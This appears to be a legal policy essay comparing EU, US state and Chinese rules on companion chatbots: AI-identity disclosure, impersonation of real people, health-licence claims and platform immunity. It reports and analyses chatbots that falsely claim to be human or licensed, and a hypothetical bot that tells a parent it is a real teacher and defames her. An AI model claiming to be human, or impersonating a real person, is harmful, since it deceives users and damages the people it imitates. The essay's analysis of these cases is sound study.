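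The EU's rule is the broadest. It applies to any AI system designed to interact directly with people (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), even if the system is not high-risk (Houthoff, *AI Act*). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed other parts of the AI Act but not this duty. According to McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026), it delayed only one part of Article 50, the duty to mark generated content, until December 2, 2026, and only for systems already on the market. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts reported by SAIG (2026).

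Under California's SB 243, the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI depends on whether a reasonable person would believe it was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test. An earlier draft, summarized by the California Assembly, would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors. The change weakens protection for adults like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was confused after a stroke. A company could argue that a reasonable person would have known Big sis Billie was a chatbot.

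New York's law avoids that argument because it covers every user of an AI companion. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a "clear and conspicuous" statement, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, whereas injured people can sue under California's law. But New York's timing might not have helped Wongbandue either. He did get a notice at the start, and his conversation was so short that a reminder due after three hours of continuous use might never have appeared.

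China's measures require more than identity disclosure. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to the full text in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a service must show pop-up reminders that the content is AI-generated when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. If a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. It may not give chats to third parties without the user's explicit consent, unless another law allows it. These duties would help the student who confides in the Socrates tutor every night more than a label would.

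Whether the measures apply might also depend on that student. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists education among the excluded services, but only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A tutor that only discusses the *Meno* would be exempt, but it might not be if it also comforted the student each evening. The fines are small for a large company, although the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

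None of the four laws explicitly requires a character to answer truthfully when an adult asks whether it is human. A company could display "This is A.I." while its Oscar Wilde character insists that he is human, and argue that it has given notice. A regulator could reply that a notice isn't clear if the product contradicts it, but would have a better case if the law also required honest answers on request, as Gausen and colleagues propose.

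### False claims to a health license

A separate California law, AB 489, covers false claims to a health license, such as the Emilie character's. Since January 1, 2026, it has forbidden AI developers and operators to use words, in advertising or in the product itself, that imply a licensed human professional is providing health care or advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it.

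Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie relies instead on an older law against unlicensed medical practice. AB 489 fits chatbots better because it does not require anyone to decide whether software can practice medicine. But it covers only health care, so if the Socrates tutor claimed to hold a teaching license, a regulator would have to rely on general consumer-protection law.

### New York's rule for minors

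New York has also passed a much stricter law, which bans 12 "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". It also may not claim a professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, or use personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier.

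Read literally, the law would make the company's Socrates tutor illegal for teenagers in New York. Socrates was human, a tutor has a professional relationship with a student, and the tutor remembers last week's conversations. The law exempts customer service and narrow research or technical assistance, but not education. A court might limit the first ban to serious claims to be human, but the word "fictional" makes that difficult, because a character in a story is human only within the story. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify the law.

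The law also requires operators to use a reasonable method to verify that users are adults before offering them these features, and accepting the birth date a user enters is not enough. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a California law signed in September that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Developers must publish the assessments every year, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). An audit could test how a character answers a child who asks whether it is human, without a ban on all fictional humans.

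### Imitations that use only text

In the United States, the right of publicity is the law that best fits a text-only imitation. The law firm Wiley, in *Is This Real?* (2026), defines it as protection against the unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. A name is therefore enough in many states, and sometimes other identifying details are enough without one. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig beside a game board like hers. But a teacher's manner of speaking would identify her only to people who know her, so her claim would depend heavily on her name.

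The word "commercial" is hard to apply. A company that sells subscriptions using Julia Angwin's name plainly uses it in trade, but a student who makes a bot of a teacher for fun probably does not.

Newer laws mostly protect faces and voices:

| Rule | Status | Does it reach a bot that uses only a name and a manner? |
|---|---|---|
| State rights of publicity | In force in many states | Often, if the use is commercial |
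| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | The name, in advertising and sales |
| NO FAKES Act | Federal bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule | In force since April 2024 | Only if it poses as a business, a government body or their staff |
| Denmark's likeness law | Proposed by the government in 2025 | Probably not |
| China's Civil Code | In force | The name; a manner alone is untested |

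The ELVIS Act extended Tennessee's protection of names and images to voices. It also made companies liable for tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's image or voice without permission. That provision leaves out names, so it would not cover a tool that only writes text. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against digital replicas, but it defines a replica as a highly realistic version of a person's voice or visual likeness. Denmark's proposal covers realistic imitations of features such as appearance and voice. The EU's separate duty to label deepfakes likewise covers images, audio and video.

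The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule does not depend on a face or a voice, but it protects organizations and leaves out private individuals. In 2024 the commission proposed extending it to them. A public school is part of local government, and the rule covers government employees, so a bot posing as a public-school teacher might break it if the impersonation were likely to affect someone's choice about goods or services, such as whether to pay for tutoring.

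The closest court decision is from China. *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a case in which users of an accounting app created "AI companions" of a public figure surnamed He, uploaded pictures of her and wrote lines for the companions to say. The Beijing Internet Court held the app's operator liable for violating her rights to her name and likeness, as well as her general personality rights, which protect dignity and freedom. The finding on general personality rights could extend to text-only cases because it concerned the illusion of interacting with the real person. But the app used her name, face and traits together, so the court did not have to decide whether her name and traits would have been enough without her face.

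Further draft rules in China cover "digital humans", defined as figures that simulate human appearance (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). This definition would seem to exclude a bot that only writes. The consultation on the draft closed on May 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*).

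### A bot of a living teacher, labeled as fiction

Suppose a student makes a bot of the philosophy teacher on a companion platform that rents its model from another company. The student gives the bot her full name and favorite phrases, labels it "fictional character" and uploads no picture. A parent asks the bot whether it is really her. The bot says yes and adds that she gives better grades to students she likes.

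The student has the fewest duties under the notice laws, which apply to operators. The right of publicity probably doesn't apply to the student either, since the student earns nothing from the bot. A California law on online impersonation, in force since 2011, does cover text. It criminalizes impersonating a real person credibly and without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The fiction label and the fact that the model, not the student, wrote the "yes" would help the student's defense. Secret instructions telling the bot to insist it is the teacher would badly weaken that defense.

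New York's and the EU's laws, if they apply, require the platform to tell the parent that the bot is AI. California's does too if a reasonable person would be misled. The words "fictional character" are not enough, because a person could be typing the character's lines. A proper AI notice would satisfy the duty to disclose, but these laws don't require the platform to add that the teacher has no connection with the bot. From January, New York's law would also make the "yes" itself unlawful if the user were a minor. California's SB 243 lets any "person" injured by a violation sue, not just users, so the teacher might try to use it. She would have to show that the missing notice caused her injury.

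Her claim over her name gets stronger once she complains, because California's publicity statute requires a knowing use, and a platform that keeps the bot online after her complaint can hardly say it did not know. The remark about grades might also be defamatory. The platform would argue that nobody should take a fictional character's statements as fact, but she could reply that the bot had just told the parent it was not fictional.

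These laws are hardest to apply to the model's developer, because it neither runs the service nor chose the name, and a general-purpose model is not a tool made mainly for copying her. If the same company supplied the model and ran the platform, as Meta does, it would also have the platform's duties. The developer is well placed to prevent the "yes" by training the model never to claim to be a real person when a user sincerely asks, but most of these laws give it little reason to do so.

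### Free speech and immunity for platforms

A platform sued in the United States can argue that the First Amendment protects its characters' words. In May 2025, in the case over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She let claims about the app's design proceed, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled in January 2026 without a higher court reviewing her decision, so the decision is weak guidance for other judges.

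The defense is reasonable for fiction. The Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children in 2011, and a conversation with Freddy Krueger resembles such a game in some ways. New York's law for minors is vulnerable to this argument because it bans fictional humans and personal opinions along with encouragement of self-harm. The self-harm ban could survive even if a court struck down the other two, since the law provides for its parts to stand separately.

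Laws that require disclosure are easier to defend than laws that require consent. US courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, and "this is not a human" is such a fact. A label also does little harm to satire, whereas a consent rule would let politicians block satire of themselves.

Platforms may also cite Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields them from liability as publishers of information someone else provides. This defense fits the teacher's profile, which the student wrote, fairly well, but it fits the bot's "yes" much less well. The law protects a company only for content it did not help create, and the company's own system composed that reply. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss the Setzer case, so the judge did not decide whether it applied.

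Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state rights of publicity. In 2007, a court in San Francisco limited it to federal intellectual property law, but in 2021 a court in Philadelphia held that it can cover state rights of publicity. The teacher's claim over her name could therefore depend on where she sues.

The Beijing court rejected a similar defense. The operator had sorted the companions by relationship, recommended them to other users and organized the users' contributions, so the court did not regard it as a neutral provider of technology. Under that reasoning, a platform that only stored the student's bot might fare better, but one that promoted the bot to the rest of the school would not.

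### Companies' own rules

Few laws clearly cover the teacher, so her quickest remedy is probably the platform's ban on impersonation. Character.AI has such a ban, and Meta permits parody, but the bots imitating Jennifer Crecente, Sewell Setzer and Taylor Swift show that companies do not reliably enforce these rules.

Companies have gone further for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Character.AI announced new age checks along with its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A platform can enforce an age limit across its whole service, but to enforce a ban on impersonation it must recognize one name among millions. Regulators also back age limits. The same article, by lawyers who specialize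 in regulatory investigations, says that some companies have changed their policies to prepare for such investigations.

Whether these rules work in practice is harder to establish. Kentucky's complaint alleges that a minor mentioned more than 50 times that she intended to commit suicide, and that the company neither notified her parents nor tried to connect her with help. The allegation concerns one user, but a company can check such a claim in its own records. China's measures would require an operator to intervene in such a case and contact the guardian, while SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service.

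### Whether the laws have changed anything

A statute is reliable evidence of what a company must do and what it risks by refusing, but not of whether the company complies or whether users understand the notice. No study seems to have measured whether any of these laws reduced the number of people who mistake a chatbot for a human or the number of bots that imitate real people. Most of the laws are too new for such a study, and the EU's notice duty had applied for only four months by December 2026.

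In the replies that Phillips collected in November 2026, some characters still claimed to be human after all four notice rules had taken effect. These replies don't prove a breach, because an operator may have displayed a proper notice, or the laws may not have governed those chats. Official data will not settle the question soon, because the reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 must state how often operators referred users to crisis services, but not how many users thought a character was a person.

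New York's law for minors gives researchers a good chance to measure whether such a law reduces false claims to be human. They could set up test accounts for teenagers in New York and in a state without such a law, then ask the same characters whether they are human before and after January 1. If false answers fell only in New York, the law would be the likely cause. A company might change its characters nationwide, which would hide the difference between the states, so researchers would also need to compare companies that serve New York with some that do not.
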